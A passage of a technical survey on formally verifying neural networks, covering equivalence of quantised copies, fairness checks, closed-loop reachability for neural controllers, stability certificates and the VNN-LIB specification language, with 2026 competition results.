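The condition limits the change in a score because requiring nearby inputs to always get the same label would be nearly useless. Any classifier that uses two labels within a connected input set would fail, since some pairs of inputs on opposite sides of the boundary between labels are arbitrarily close together. A user who cares about labels has to exclude inputs near the boundary, for example by applying the condition only where the top score leads by some margin.

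Tracking differences can also be imprecise for global robustness. If both inputs of the small network can change by up to $\epsilon$, each neuron's input changes by up to $2\epsilon$, and adding the two neurons' limits gives a change in $y$ of up to $4\epsilon$. The true limit is $2\epsilon$, because a change in $x_2$ pushes the two neurons in opposite directions. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, tracking differences gives a limit of 0.4, while the true limit is 0.2. Using separate output ranges gives a limit of 2, however small $\epsilon$ is.

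### Comparing a network with its copy

Developers often change a network after they have verified it. They may retrain it on new data, or *quantise* it, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. The old proofs are about the old weights. One option is to verify every property again. Another is to prove that the new network $g$ stays close to the old network $f$:

$$x \in X \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; |f(x) - g(x)| \le \delta.$$

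*Equivalence* compares two runs that share an input but use different weights. It usually allows a small difference between the outputs. For classifiers, it can instead require both networks to choose the same label.

Suppose a compressed copy of the small network stores the first neuron's two weights as 0.95 instead of 1. Both networks have an exact output range of $[0, 2]$, which only shows that their outputs differ by at most 2 on any given input. Analysing the networks together gives a tighter bound. The second neuron is the same in both, so it cancels out when we subtract one output from the other. The first neuron's input differs by $0.05(x_1 + x_2)$, which is at most 0.1 in size, so the outputs also differ by at most 0.1.

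The old proofs then carry over if their margin is at least as large as the difference between the two networks' outputs. The original network satisfies $y \le 2$, so the copy satisfies $y \le 2.1$ and stays below 2.5 without new analysis. If the proof for the original had established only $y \le 2.5$, it would guarantee only $y \le 2.6$ for the copy.

### The relational ACAS Xu benchmarks

VNN-COMP 2026 introduced two benchmarks, monotonic_acasxu and isomorphic_acasxu, that need several copies of a network. Each has 50 instances with an average time limit of about 100 seconds, and both exist only in the new version of the property language. They were in the extended track, which was for benchmarks that fewer than half of the participants had voted to include in the main track.

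Ladner and colleagues had not yet received descriptions of either benchmark from its designers, so the exact properties are unclear. The first appears from its name to check monotonicity. In the property language, two networks are isomorphic if they have the same structure, even if their weights differ. Roy and colleagues say such pairs can be used to check whether a network is still equivalent to the original after retraining or quantisation, and isomorphic_acasxu may test something similar.

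The table shows the results for every tool that settled at least one instance.

| Tool | Isomorphic: property holds | Isomorphic: violated | Monotonic: property holds | Monotonic: violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 46 | 4 | 0 | 50 |
| PyRAT | 40 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Vibecheck | 34 | 4 | 0 | 50 |
| CORA | 28 | 4 | 0 | 47 |
| NNV | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 |

α,β-CROWN settled all 100 instances. The developers of n2v entered it in every benchmark, but it has no results on these two. The competition report leaves out tools that timed out on every instance of a benchmark. NeuralSAT's developers entered it only in the main track.

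The two benchmarks test different abilities. Every monotonic instance has a counterexample consisting of one pair of inputs, so sampling or a gradient attack may be enough to find it. The results therefore don't measure how well the tools can prove monotonicity. NNV, which starts by running the network on sample inputs, found all 50 of these counterexamples but settled none of the isomorphic instances.

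The isomorphic benchmark is a better test of whether tools can prove a property, because the property holds in 46 of the 50 instances. PyRAT proved 40 of those 46 using zonotopes that track relations between the networks, but it found none of the four counterexamples. The original ACAS Xu networks are small, and if these benchmarks use networks of similar size, success on them is weak evidence that the tools could compare two large image classifiers.

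### Fairness for one person at a time

Fairness properties also compare runs. For example, a lender may want to show that changing only an applicant's recorded sex does not change the decision.

FairNNV, the part of NNV that checks fairness, supports two definitions. Write a person's data as $(a, u)$, where $a$ is the sensitive attribute and $u$ is the list of other features, and let $c(a, u)$ be the label that the network predicts. For a person $(a_0, u_0)$:

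- *Counterfactual fairness* requires $c(a, u_0) = c(a_0, u_0)$ for every permitted value of $a$.
- *Individual fairness* at radius $\epsilon$ requires $c(a, u) = c(a_0, u_0)$ for every permitted $a$ and every $u$ whose features each lie within $\epsilon$ of those in $u_0$.

Both definitions start from one fixed person, so the original prediction is known and NNV needs only one set of inputs. The check is much like one for local robustness, except that one input can take its full range of values. Tumlin and colleagues report the results as a Verified Fairness score, the percentage of tested people for whom NNV proves the property.

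*Fairify* (2022) checks a more demanding version of individual fairness that covers all pairs of similar people, including people who are not in any dataset. Verifiers for local properties cannot check this version, so *Fairify* uses an SMT solver, a general-purpose program for logical and arithmetic constraints. *Fairify* keeps each query small by dividing the input space into parts and removing neurons that are always inactive. If the property fails, the solver can return a counterexample.

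Tumlin and colleagues tested FairNNV on the Adult Census dataset, which researchers commonly use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Their small network has two hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons, and their medium network has one hidden layer of 50.

| Property | Small: verified | Small: seconds per person | Medium: verified | Medium: seconds per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
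| Counterfactual | 89% | 0.78 | 87% | 0.72 |
| Individual, radius 0.01 | 87% | 0.89 | 86% | 2.64 |
| Individual, radius 0.02 | 84% | 1.06 | 84% | 5.76 |
| Individual, radius 0.03 | 81% | 1.40 | 82% | 10.10 |
| Individual, radius 0.05 | 69% | 2.17 | 71% | 21.75 |
| Individual, radius 0.07 | 50% | 3.41 | 50% | 39.73 |
| Individual, radius 0.10 | 22% | 5.53 | 27% | 98.70 |

When only the sensitive attribute changes, FairNNV verifies counterfactual fairness for 87 to 89 per cent of people, taking under a second for each. If the attribute has only two values in the data, a developer can check this for one person by running the network twice. Formal verification is more useful when other features can also change, because there are then too many combinations to test.

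The fall to 22 per cent at radius 0.10 doesn't directly measure discrimination, because any useful classifier has to change its answer somewhere. People close to that boundary will fail at a large enough radius even if the sensitive attribute has no effect. Running the same test with the attribute held fixed would help separate this effect from the attribute's. The score also doesn't distinguish people with a real counterexample from people for whom the analysis was inconclusive.

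### What these fairness proofs miss

A network can ignore a sensitive attribute and still discriminate through features correlated with it. Suppose a lender's network approves everyone who lives in one district and rejects everyone else. Changing an applicant's recorded ethnicity never changes the decision, so the network would get a perfect score for counterfactual fairness. But if 80 per cent of one ethnic group and 20 per cent of another live in that district, the groups' approval rates are also 80 and 20 per cent.

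Checking individual fairness would not reveal the problem either if the radius is too small to include a change of district. A larger radius might include that change, but it would also include many changes that should affect the decision.

In research on causal models, counterfactual fairness usually has a stronger meaning, in which changing the attribute also changes any features it influences. FairNNV keeps every other feature fixed, so its proofs don't cover this version.

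*Group fairness* addresses the district example directly by comparing how often each group gets a favourable decision. For two groups $A$ and $B$, one common version requires

$$\big|\,P(\text{approved} \mid A) - P(\text{approved} \mid B)\,\big| \le \delta.$$

These probabilities depend on how many people have each combination of features. A reachable set contains the possible outputs but not how common they are. Even the exact set of inputs that violate a property is not enough to calculate the probability of a violation. In the small network, the inputs that give $y > 1.5$ fill about 14 per cent of the square, but the probability of drawing one can differ from 14 per cent if the inputs are not spread evenly.

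A tool for group fairness therefore needs a description of the population and a way to calculate with probabilities. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks Against Group Fairness* (2021) learns a Markov chain, a model that moves between states with fixed probabilities, and analyses the chain instead of the network. The result is "probably approximately correct", meaning that the estimated probabilities are very likely to be within a stated error. The method works on feed-forward and recurrent networks, and the analysis can help explain why a network is unfair. Tumlin and colleagues plan to add group fairness to FairNNV. For now, they do not consider FairNNV directly comparable with FairSquare and Justicia, which mainly target probabilistic or group fairness.

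### Uncertain weights

An equivalence proof compares two known networks, but sometimes the developer doesn't know the exact weights that will be in use, because the network has yet to be quantised or faulty hardware may alter some stored values. ModelStar, another part of NNV, gives each affected weight an interval and checks the property for every network that the intervals allow.

ModelStar uses a star set whose variables stand for changes in the weights. In the two-label example from the previous section, the input $(0.5, 0.3)$ gives scores of 0.8 and 0.2. If each of the four weights can change by up to 0.05, the neurons receive

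$$z_1 = 0.8 + 0.5a_1 + 0.3a_2, \qquad z_2 = 0.2 + 0.5a_3 + 0.3a_4, \qquad |a_i| \le 0.05.$$

So $z_1$ lies between 0.76 and 0.84, and $z_2$ between 0.16 and 0.24. The first label wins for every permitted choice of weights.

This description of the layer is exact because the input is fixed, which makes each neuron's value linear in the weights. If a later layer also has uncertain weights, it multiplies them by values that are already uncertain. A star set can't represent the resulting products, such as $a_1a_5$, exactly, so ModelStar has to over-approximate them. Uncertain inputs lead to similar products.

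The size of the intervals can represent quantisation error. Storing weights with $b$ bits divides a layer's range of weights into about $2^b$ steps, and rounding to the nearest step moves a weight by at most half a step. With 8 bits, half a step is about $1/512$ of the range, or 0.2 per cent. Each bit removed doubles the maximum error, to about 0.4 per cent with 7 bits.

Tumlin and colleagues tested ModelStar on a classifier of handwritten digits with five hidden layers, using 100 images and changing the weights of one layer at a time. With a change of 0.2 per cent in layer fc_4, ModelStar proved that 69 images would keep a safe classification. Certificated-Robust, one of two earlier methods in the comparison, proved this for 13. Each method was inconclusive on the rest, so the difference is in the precision of the analysis. ModelStar did at least as well as both earlier methods throughout.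 It can also give every weight its own interval, but the team used intervals of equal size because the other methods require the same interval for a whole row or matrix.

This result is far from verifying an 8-bit version of the classifier, because quantising a network normally rounds the weights in many layers at once and the test changed only one. ModelStar accepts changes in several layers, but the computation required rises quickly. A layer that connects 256 neurons to another 256 has 65,536 weights, and extra variables in the star set slow down the linear programs for later layers. So far, ModelStar supports weight changes only in fully connected and two-dimensional convolutional layers.

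ModelStar's proofs also leave out part of the quantisation error. They cover the change in the stored weights but not the further rounding that can occur as the network runs, since quantised networks often use *fixed-point arithmetic*, which keeps a fixed number of digits. A developer who already has the quantised copy can verify it directly with another tool, but that proof will also omit the later rounding if the tool treats the arithmetic as exact.

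## Control loops and neural differential equations

The properties described so far concern a single run of a network or a comparison of two runs. A network that steers a vehicle runs repeatedly, and each command changes the state the network reads next. Proving a property of each individual command is therefore not enough to show where a sequence of commands will take the vehicle.

VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, advises pilots to climb or descend. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which the aircraft must be more than 100 feet above or below an intruder at each of the next ten seconds. Suppose the aircraft starts 129 feet above the intruder and is sinking at 25.5 feet per second. The strongest climb that any advisory permits is an acceleration of one third of gravity, or about 10.7 feet per second squared. After two seconds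 at that acceleration, the aircraft is only 99.5 feet above the intruder. The property therefore fails from this state even if a verifier can prove that the network gives the best possible advisory.

### From one state to a set of states

A control loop consists of a network and a *plant*, the physical system that the network controls. The plant's state $x$ might hold positions, speeds and angles. It changes according to a differential equation $\dot{x} = f(x, u)$, where $u$ is the network's command. In a digital controller, the cycle is:

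1. The network reads the current state $x_k$.
2. It returns a command $u_k$.
3. The plant moves for one control period while the command stays constant.
4. The network reads the new state $x_{k+1}$, and the cycle repeats.

In a benchmark on adaptive cruise control, the controller issues a command every 0.1 seconds. The car in front brakes, and the controller has to keep a safe distance for 5 seconds, which takes 50 commands.

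*Closed-loop reachability* runs this cycle on sets. The tool starts with all permitted initial states and bounds the commands the network could give for them. It then encloses every state the plant could pass through during the period, and starts the next cycle from the set at the end of the period. The system is safe over the time span if none of these sets touches the unsafe region. To prove that the system reaches a goal at a given time, the tool must show that the whole set at that time lies inside the goal.

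### How errors grow from step to step

Take a plant with one state variable and a controller that pushes it halfway back to zero:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k, \qquad u_k = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,x_k.$$

A ReLU network can compute this command exactly, as $-\tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The state halves at every step, so it converges to zero from any starting point.

Suppose a tool bounds the state and the command by separate intervals. If $x_0$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, then $u_0$ lies in $[-0.5, 0.5]$. Adding the intervals gives a bound of $[-1.5, 1.5]$ for $x_1$, but its true range is $[-0.5, 0.5]$.

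| Step | True range | Separate intervals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ±1 | ±1 |
| 1 | ±0.5 | ±1.5 |
| 2 | ±0.25 | ±2.25 |
| 5 | ±0.03 | ±7.6 |
| 10 | ±0.001 | ±57.7 |

The interval calculation includes the combination of state 1 and command $+0.5$, although the network outputs $+0.5$ only at state $-1$. This error recurs at every step, and each step starts from a set that the previous step has already enlarged.

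The tool can avoid this problem by writing the initial state as a variable $e$ between $-1$ and 1. Then $u_0 = -\tfrac{1}{2}e$ and $x_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}e$ exactly. For a realistic network, the tool can only approximate the command. If it adds a new error of ±0.1 at each step, the half-width of the set follows $r_{k+1} = \tfrac{1}{2}r_k + 0.1$. The half-width falls from 1 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, and approaches 0.2, because the loop halves old errors at each step while the tool adds new ones.

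In a loop that multiplies deviations by 1.2 at each step instead, errors of ±0.1 build up to ±2.6 after ten steps. The number of steps matters too. In the CartPole benchmark, a controller balances a pole on a cart and acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, or 500 steps. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency is a reason most tools fail on the benchmark.

### Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes

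Physical systems are rarely linear, so a tool needs a way to keep the link to the initial state through sines, products and the passage of time. A *Taylor model* is a polynomial in the initial state plus an interval that covers whatever the polynomial misses. For a pendulum at angle $e$ between $-1$ and 1,

$$\sin e \;\in\; e - \tfrac{1}{6}e^3 + [-0.0084,\ 0.0084].$$

The polynomial can also include time. If $\dot{x} = -x$ and $x(0) = e$, then for $t \ge 0$

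$$x(t) \;\in\; e\left(1 - t + \tfrac{1}{2}t^2\right) + \left[-\tfrac{1}{6}t^3,\ \tfrac{1}{6}t^3\right].$$

After 0.1 seconds this gives $0.905e$, with an error of less than 0.0002. The tool substitutes this result into the calculation for the next period, so everything except the small error interval is still expressed in terms of the system's starting state.

The network's bounds have to fit this form. CROWN-Reach, an extension of α,β-CROWN to control loops, bounds the commands by linear functions of the state and inserts these bounds into the Taylor model. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network. Users set the polynomial's degree in time and its degree in the initial state separately. In the settings its developers report for 2026, the degree is 3 or 5 in time and always 1 in the initial state.

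CORA uses *polynomial zonotopes*, which extend ordinary zonotopes with products and powers of the variables. They can keep a term like $e_1e_2$, which an ordinary zonotope has to replace with a new variable, so the term cancels if a later step subtracts it. The number of terms grows with every multiplication, so a tool eventually has to merge some of them, which loses some information about how the values depend on each other.

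### What the tools proved in 2026

ARCH-COMP is an annual friendly competition for tools that verify physical systems, and one of its categories covers loops with neural controllers. In 2026, CORA, CROWN-Reach, JuliaReach and immrax (from the Georgia Institute of Technology) attempted 12 benchmarks on the same hardware. The table gives the time in seconds for each proof on ten of the benchmarks. A dash means the tool has no reported result.

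| Benchmark | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Cart with a rotating weight (TORA), ReLU controller | 9.0 | 2.9 | – | 65.6 |
| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | – | 7.1 |
| Single pendulum | 4.1 | 0.6 | Violated | 4.1 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | Not proved | 67.3 | – | 824.7 |
| Attitude control | 5.2 | 3.2 | Unclear | 7.2 |
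| Quadrotor | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | – | Not proved |
| Navigation, standard controller | 411.6 | 134.9 | – | Not proved |
| Navigation, robust controller | 2.3 | 22.5 | 32.6 | 7.6 |
| Spacecraft docking | Not proved | – | – | Not proved |
| CartPole | Not proved | Not proved | – | – |

CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach all found violations on the airplane benchmark. They also found one for the second, "more robust" double-pendulum controller, which must meet a stricter property. Simulations have numerical errors, so a simulated run that leaves the safe region does not quite prove a violation. CORA and JuliaReach therefore enclose the failing run in reachable sets.

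After most VerticalCAS advisories, the pilot can choose among several accelerations, and the property should hold for every choice. The tools had to simplify this problem. CORA and CROWN-Reach fixed the choice in advance, always taking either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder. With the middle acceleration, they proved the property for initial sink rates of 19.5 and 22.5 feet per second and found violations at 25.5 and 28.5. The arithmetic at the start of this section shows that no controller could have satisfied the property at 25.5, and the same is true at 28.5. At 22.5, the outcome depends on the pilot, because the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest to the intruder leads to a violation.

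immrax treats the network as reacting continuously, whereas the benchmarks hold each command for a full period. This changes the system, so its violation on the single pendulum doesn't contradict the other tools' proofs. Its attitude-control result is unclear because Sasaki and colleagues' table lists a violation while their text reports a proof.

Tools usually split the initial set when the computed sets grow too large. CROWN-Reach cut the quadrotor's initial set into 1,024 pieces and needed almost an hour, while CORA's proof took 33 seconds. Another option is to prove the property for a smaller initial set. CORA did this for CartPole, shrinking the set to 40 per cent of its width in each of four dimensions, which leaves under 3 per cent of the volume. JuliaReach proved the quadrotor property for a set one hundredth as wide in each of six dimensions, or a trillionth of the volume.

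Changing how the controller is trained can help more than either. In the navigation task, where a robot must avoid an obstacle, CORA verified a controller about 180 times faster when it had been trained on sets of states instead of single states.

No tool has solved the docking benchmark, in which a spacecraft's speed must stay below a limit that depends on its distance from the target. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the property being nonlinear. The initial set also leaves very little room for approximation error, because at its worst corner the spacecraft starts at a speed of 0.396 and the limit is 0.403.

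All these controllers are small, with at most about a thousand neurons and 12 inputs. The tools solve nearly the same set of problems as in 2025, although JuliaReach has become faster.

CORA is the only tool that entered both this category and VNN-COMP in 2026. Most of the 13 VNN-COMP entrants have no method for computing how a plant's state changes over time. The α,β-CROWN team takes part in both competitions but enters CROWN-Reach in this one. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues list NNV among the five entrants in *ARCH-COMP24 Category Report* (2024), and again in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025). NNV did not take part in 2026, although three of its developers co-wrote that year's report.

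### Proving a certificate instead

Closed-loop reachability covers a limited time span. A *certificate* is a function whose behaviour over one step implies a property of all future steps, so an ordinary verifier can check it.

Suppose a system should settle at the state 0, and let $x'$ be the state that follows $x$ when the controller is in charge. A *Lyapunov function* $V$ is zero at 0 and satisfies

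$$V(x) > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad V(x') < V(x)$$

at every other state in some region. It behaves like energy in a system with friction. If $V$ and the system are continuous and the region is a closed and bounded set of the form $V(x) \le c$, every trajectory that starts there stays there and approaches 0.

For the system that halves its state, $V(x) = |x|$ works because $V(x') = \tfrac{1}{2}|x|$. This $V$ is itself a small ReLU network, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. A developer can join the controller, a model of the plant and two copies of $V$ into one larger network with the outputs $V(x)$ and $V(x') - V(x)$. Stability then becomes an input-output query, whose counterexamples are states with

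$$c_1 < V(x) < c_2 \quad\text{and}\quad V(x') - V(x) \ge 0.$$

With $c_1 = 0.1$ and $c_2 = 1$, the change in $V$ is always below $-0.05$, so no counterexample exists. The query must exclude the state 0, where $V$ cannot decrease. Very close to 0, the decrease is so small that a slight approximation error would hide it.

The LSNC-ReLU benchmark at VNN-COMP contains queries of this kind about a simulated quadrotor with six state variables. Each of its 80 instances covers a randomly chosen ring $c_1 < V(x) < c_2$. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both solved every instance, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for the other 12. NNV found nine of the counterexamples but proved no instances. Proving every instance would establish stability only if the rings together covered the region of interest.

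The benchmark also replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so the tools don't have to handle sines and cosines. The proofs therefore apply to the approximation. A developer could allow for the approximation error by requiring a larger decrease. In the one-variable example, $V$ falls by at least 0.05 in the ring and never changes by more than the state does, so the conclusion still holds if the real next state is always within 0.05 of the predicted one.

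The cersyve benchmark deals with safety rather than stability. Its certificates mark out a set $S$ of states and have to meet two conditions:

- every state in $S$ satisfies the safety constraint;
- the state that follows any state in $S$ is also in $S$.

A system that starts in $S$ then stays safe for as long as it runs. An empty $S$ would meet both conditions but be useless, so the developer also has to check that $S$ contains the states where the system will start. *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024), the paper behind the benchmark, adds a training term that enlarges $S$. The method produced verified certificates for all nine control tasks in the paper. The paper notes that developers using the method in the real world would also have to account for the error in a learned model of the plant.

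At VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and NeuralSAT settled all 12 cersyve instances, six of which hold. PyRAT and CORA each missed one proof. n2v found all six counterexamples but proved none of the certificates, and NNV proved one.

To use a certificate, someone has to find a suitable function. If one function fails, the system may still be safe, since a different function might work. A Lyapunov function also doesn't show by itself when the system will reach its goal, whereas reachability analysis can show that the navigation robot is at its goal after exactly 6 seconds.

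### Neural differential equations

In a *neural ordinary differential equation* (neural ODE), a network $g$ describes how fast a state changes:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = g(z), \qquad z(0) = x.$$

The output of a neural differential equation is its state at some later time $T$. The state changes continuously, whereas an ordinary network has a fixed list of layers for a tool to work through. To compute a reachable set, the tool has to enclose the solutions for all permitted starting points over the whole interval from 0 to $T$.

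The simplest alternative is to divide the time into steps of length $s$ and compute $z_{k+1} = z_k + s\,g(z_k)$. Each step adds $s\,g(z_k)$ to its input, so the result is a residual network. Any toolbox that accepts residual networks, such as ModelVerification.jl, could check this network if the toolbox also has rules for the operations in $g$.

Replacing a neural ODE with a residual network can change whether a property holds. Suppose $g(z) = -z$, $z(0)$ is between 0 and 1, and the property is that $z(1)$ is always at most 0.36. The residual network takes ten steps of length 0.1, which multiply the state by $0.9^{10}$, or about 0.349, so the property holds. The true solution of the neural ODE multiplies it by $e^{-1}$, or about 0.368, so the property fails. If the deployed program itself takes ten such steps, the residual network is the right thing to verify. If it uses a more accurate solver,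 the proof also needs a bound on the difference between the solver's output and the residual network's.

NNV's developers say in Ladner and colleagues' report that it handles neural ODEs directly. No benchmark description in either 2026 competition mentions a neural ODE, so the competitions provide no independent test of this. The closest evidence is from the control loops in ARCH-COMP, where tools also have to enclose the solutions of differential equations. The largest plant with a proof for its full initial set is the quadrotor, with 12 state variables over 5 seconds, and the longest time span is 20 seconds, for a plant with four state variables. By comparison, a neural ODE that worked directly on greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels would have 784 state variables.

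Longer time spans are harder because small differences can grow exponentially. If two nearby states can move apart at a rate of up to twice their distance, an early error can grow by a factor of up to $e^{2}$, or about 7, after one unit of time and about 22,000 after five. These are worst-case figures, and a system whose states move closer together is much easier to enclose.

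## Specification languages and the platforms built on them

Verifiers read properties from a file, but for several years the standard file format could not express many of the properties described in the last two sections, so developers rewrote their networks to work around this. A new version of the format and several platforms now make much of this manual rewriting unnecessary.

Most verifiers take two files, an ONNX file that holds the trained network and a VNN-LIB file that describes the counterexample to look for. NeVer2 is a verifier based on star sets. Its *Command-line interface* gives a typical command, which names the two files and an algorithm and can include a time limit. Keeping the files separate lets a developer check one network against many properties, and lets the verifier read the same network file that the developer will deploy.

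### The network file

ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) stores a network as a graph. Each node is an operator, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, and the edges carry arrays of numbers, called *tensors*, from one node to the next. The small network from the earlier sections needs three nodes: a matrix multiplication that produces $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$, a ReLU, and a second matrix multiplication that adds the two results.

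Machine-learning libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow support ONNX, so verifiers don't need a separate loader for each library. However, *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) counts 193 operators in the format, and a verifier can analyse only those it has rules for.

The loader also has to interpret each tensor correctly. According to NNV's *ONNX & VNNLIB Support*, users who load a file through MATLAB's importer specify the order of the input's dimensions with a short code, such as `BCSS` for batch, channel and two spatial dimensions.

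An ONNX file may also leave out part of the computation. Developers often rescale the inputs in separate code before passing them to the network. The bounds in the property file then have to use the rescaled values, even if an engineer wrote the property in feet or degrees.

### A property in VNN-LIB 1.0

VNN-LIB 1.0 borrows its notation from SMT-LIB, the standard language for general-purpose constraint solvers. The question of whether $y$ is at most 2.5 in the small network becomes:

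```
; the input square
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X0) (<= X0 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X1) (<= X1 1.0)))
; the violation
(assert (>= Y0 2.5))
```

Lines that start with a semicolon are comments. `X0` and `X1` are the first and second inputs, and `Y0` is the output. The operator comes before its arguments, so `(<= -1.0 X0)` means $-1 \le x_1$. The first two assertions keep both inputs inside the square.

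The last assertion reverses the property, so the answer that proves it is unsat.

The exact negation of "at most 2.5" is "greater than 2.5", which would need `>` instead of `>=`. Some parsers, including the one Agate used at VNN-COMP 2026, reject strict inequalities. With `>=`, an output of exactly 2.5 also counts as a counterexample, but an unsat answer still proves the property. The choice makes no difference here because $y$ never exceeds 2.

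For local robustness, the last assertion joins several conditions with `or`, one for each label that could overtake the original. The input bounds take up far more space, since bounding each input value of VGG-16 from above and below needs 301,056 inequalities. People usually generate such files with a program, and Alberti and colleagues note that they are hard to read and maintain.

### The faults of version 1.0

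Roy and colleagues identify four faults in this version of the language:

1. **It has no formal syntax.** Developers wrote their own parsers, which accept incompatible variants of the language.
2. **It covers only one network, with one input tensor and one output tensor.** To compare two networks, a user has to merge their files first.
3. **It has no number types.** Networks usually run in floating-point arithmetic, but many solvers treat them as functions on the real numbers. The author of a query cannot specify which is intended.
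4. **It has no formal semantics.** No exact rule turns a file into a mathematical problem, so nobody can prove that a solver or a translation tool handles the file correctly.

Even the variable names differ, with Roy and colleagues writing `X0`, as above, while competition files generally write `X_0` and declare each variable first. Published descriptions also conflict on what the language allows. Alberti and colleagues say it permits linear arithmetic constraints on inputs and outputs, whereas Ladner and colleagues say it cannot express linear arithmetic constraints.

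### Moving the property into the network

When VNN-LIB could not express a condition, benchmark designers often added it to the network as extra layers. LinearizeNN, the aircraft-taxiing benchmark, requires the controller's output to stay close to a linear function of its input. An output condition in VNN-LIB could not refer to the inputs, so the designers added a skip connection that carries the input values to the end of the network and a linear layer that computes the comparison.

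The same method works on the small network. Suppose the property is $y \le x_1 + 1.5$. The developer adds a skip connection from $x_1$ and a final layer that computes $w = y - x_1$. The condition becomes $w \le 1.5$, which refers only to the output. The largest value of $w$ over the square is 1, so the property holds.

The extra layers are affine, so they add little difficulty for most verification methods. At VNN-COMP 2026, nine tools settled all 60 LinearizeNN instances.

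The ml4acopf benchmark needed more complicated layers. Its networks predict how to run an electricity grid, and the properties limit how far a prediction can violate physical and operating constraints. For example, the net power at each connection point must match the flows in the attached lines. Calculating the violations involves squares, sines and cosines. VNN-LIB has no trigonometric functions, so the designers put the whole calculation into a second part of the network, which outputs the size of each violation. The property file only has to limit those outputs.

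This moves the difficulty from the specification language to the verifier, which now needs rules for sines and cosines. Of the 69 instances, α,β-CROWN settled 68, Vibecheck 66, NeuralSAT 48, PyRAT 40 and NNV 19.

### What version 2.0 adds

Daggitt's *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* announced the new version in December 2025. Roy and colleagues set out its theoretical foundations the following year. A 2.0 file begins with the language version, then declares one or more networks, and ends with assertions about their variables.

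The monotonicity property of the small network, whose counterexamples consist of two runs, shows how this works. After the version line, the file reads:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X float32 [2])
  (declare-output Y float32 [1]))

(declare-network f2
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input V float32 [2])
  (declare-output W float32 [1]))

(assert (and (<= -1.0 X[0]) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
(assert (and (<= -1.0 X[1]) (<= X[1] 1.0)))
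(assert (<= V[0] 1.0))

(assert (<= X[0] V[0]))
(assert (== X[1] V[1]))
(assert (< W[0] Y[0]))
```

The first declaration introduces a network `f` with an input tensor `X` of two numbers and an output tensor `Y` of one number. The second introduces another run of the same network, with its own input `V` and output `W`. The line `(equal-to f)` specifies that both runs use the same ONNX file, so the solver can reuse bounds from one run in the other.

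The next five assertions keep both inputs inside the square. Indices start at zero, so `X[0]` is the first element of `X`. The last two of the five, `(<= X[0] V[0])` and `(== X[1] V[1])`, also require the second run to have an equal or higher $x_1$ and the same $x_2$. The final assertion requires the second run's output to be lower. No pair of inputs satisfies all six, so the correct answer is unsat.

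The last line needs a strict inequality. With `<=`, any two identical inputs would count as a counterexample, because their outputs are also identical. A tool that does not accept strict inequalities therefore cannot check this property exactly as written.

To compare a network with a retrained or quantised copy with the same structure, the user writes `isomorphic-to` instead of `equal-to` and supplies a separate ONNX file for each network.

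A network can also have several inputs and outputs. Roy and colleagues give the example of a network that receives an image and a list of facts about it, and returns a box around an object and a score for each label. The solver matches the declared tensors to those in the ONNX file by order rather than by name, so a developer can rename or re-export the network without rewriting the query.

Hidden layers are an exception, because the query has to give the name of the tensor in the ONNX file. If the ReLU in the small network produces a tensor called `relu_out`, the declaration of `f` can include

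```
(declare-hidden H float32 [2] "relu_out")
```

The assertions can then refer to the two hidden neurons as `H[0]` and `H[1]`. For example, a user could ask whether both can equal 2 at once, a combination the interval bounds allowed but the network cannot produce. If a new export renames the tensor, the user has to update the query.

Version 2.0 removes the need for LinearizeNN's workaround. An assertion can combine inputs and outputs, so $y \le x_1 + 1.5$ becomes a search for inputs that satisfy

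```
(assert (> (- Y[0] X[0]) 1.5))
```

The designers of ml4acopf would still need their extra layers. The grammar has addition, subtraction and multiplication, but no sines or cosines.

Some properties also cannot be expressed in VNN-LIB 2.0 because a query can only check whether suitable inputs exist. For example, an engineer may want to show that, in every situation, at least one permitted command keeps an aircraft safe. A counterexample is a situation in which every command fails, but VNN-LIB 2.0 cannot express "every command" unless there are few enough commands to list one by one. Queries also cannot refer to the slope of a network, although bounding the slope is one way to prove monotonicity. Roy and colleagues say they have received a proposal to add derivatives.

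### Number types and changing ONNX versions

Each declaration in a 2.0 query states a number type, such as `float32`. The two sides of a comparison must have the same type, and the standard does not allow automatic conversion.

This rule makes some quantised networks awkward to compare with their originals. `isomorphic-to` allows the two networks to have different number types, but if the original returns `float32` and the quantised copy returns `float16`, an assertion cannot compare their outputs directly. It can if the copy takes and returns `float32` and uses fewer bits only internally.

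The other option is to give every tensor the special type `real`, which explicitly allows the solver to treat the networks as functions on the real numbers. Many solvers already do this implicitly. Their results may be wrong for the floating-point network that actually runs, and the query's author accepts that risk by writing `real`. Roy and colleagues chose this compromise so that existing solvers could comply with the standard while their developers work towards exact floating-point analysis.

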